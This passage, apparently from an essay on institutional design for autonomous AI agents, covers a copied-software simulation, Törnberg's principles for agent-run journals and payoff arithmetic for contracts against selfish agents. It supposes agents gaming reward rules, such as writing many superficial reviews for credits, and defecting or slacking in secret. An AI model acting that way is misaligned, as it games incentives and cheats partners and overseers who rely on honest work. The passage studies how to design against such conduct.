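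In one simulation, sixteen providers and sixteen copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy became an independent supplier that earned its own fees. Under another, the original provider licensed the copied skill and received the payment, while a temporary worker with no account did each task and then disappeared. Under a third, copies became successors that shared their originals' obligations. The software did the same work in all three cases, but there were 40 economic participants in the first and third cases and 24 in the second.

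No task failed, so the simulation could not show whether shared obligations change anyone's behaviour, and Gurney makes no claim about incentives or efficiency. The simulation does expose a difficulty in designing for selfish agents: the designer has to know whose interest to appeal to. A fine might deter the licence holder, but it would deter nobody if it fell on a temporary worker with no account.

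*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) treats lessons from human institutions as hypotheses to test on agents. It proposes seven principles and applies them to journals in which AI agents write and review research.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example for a research journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Free-riding | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
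| Accountable authority that members can contest | Bias and capture | Editors qualify by their record, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Conflicting incentives | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance |
| Independent perspectives | Errors that agents share | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
| Criticism and correction | Mistakes that persist | Replications and challenges earn rewards |
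| Human direction | Goals that nobody authorised | People set research priorities and agents choose methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Unintended effects of rules | Researchers compare rules on matched groups of agents |

Several of these rules would work on selfish agents, but only up to a point. If reviewing earns credits, a selfish agent will write many superficial reviews. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but someone has to do that honestly, so the journal eventually has to rely on a person or on an agent's goodwill. Because agents are easy to copy and replace, Törnberg would hold their operators responsible. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles, and offers it as an illustration, not as evidence that they work.

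### What each design loses when it is wrong

The table gives the two firms' combined payoff under each design, to show how much is lost by misjudging the agents. Here, a prosocial firm is one with a λ above 2, and the last row assumes that the contract makes prosocial firms selfish.

| | Both prosocial | One selfish | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill alone | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Contract against defection | 24 | 23 | 23 |
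| Contract that displaces all goodwill | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Two selfish firms would earn 23 points with a contract and nothing without one, so wrongly trusting them loses 23 points. Wrongly suspecting two prosocial firms loses at most 1. If the two firms use the same model, so that both are selfish with probability q and both prosocial otherwise, goodwill alone earns 24(1 − q) points on average. Even a contract that destroyed all goodwill would then do better if q were above 1/24, or about 4%. This threshold depends on how much the contract leaves uncovered. If hidden slacking reduced earnings by 12 points instead of 1, that contract would do better only if q were above one-half.

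A mixed design could start with trust and impose the contract after the first visible defection. Over ten rounds, two prosocial firms would earn 240. Two selfish firms would earn 207, whether they defected in the first round or the last. Imposing the contract from the start would yield 230 if it displaced all goodwill, so starting with trust is better if q is below about 30%. Screening agents first would lower q, but a selfish agent that passed would leave an honest partner 6 points worse off than if they had not dealt with each other. Keeping the contract alongside screening would limit the total loss to 1 point.

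Huang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for real models. In the prisoner's dilemma, enforcing the agreement lowered the share of best outcomes by about 1 point for uninstructed models and raised it by about 29 points for selfishly instructed ones. On that measure, enforcement is worthwhile if operators give selfish instructions to more than about 5% of pairs. In the stag hunt, enforcement lowered the share by 12 points for uninstructed models and raised it by 15 for selfishly instructed ones, so the threshold is about 44%.
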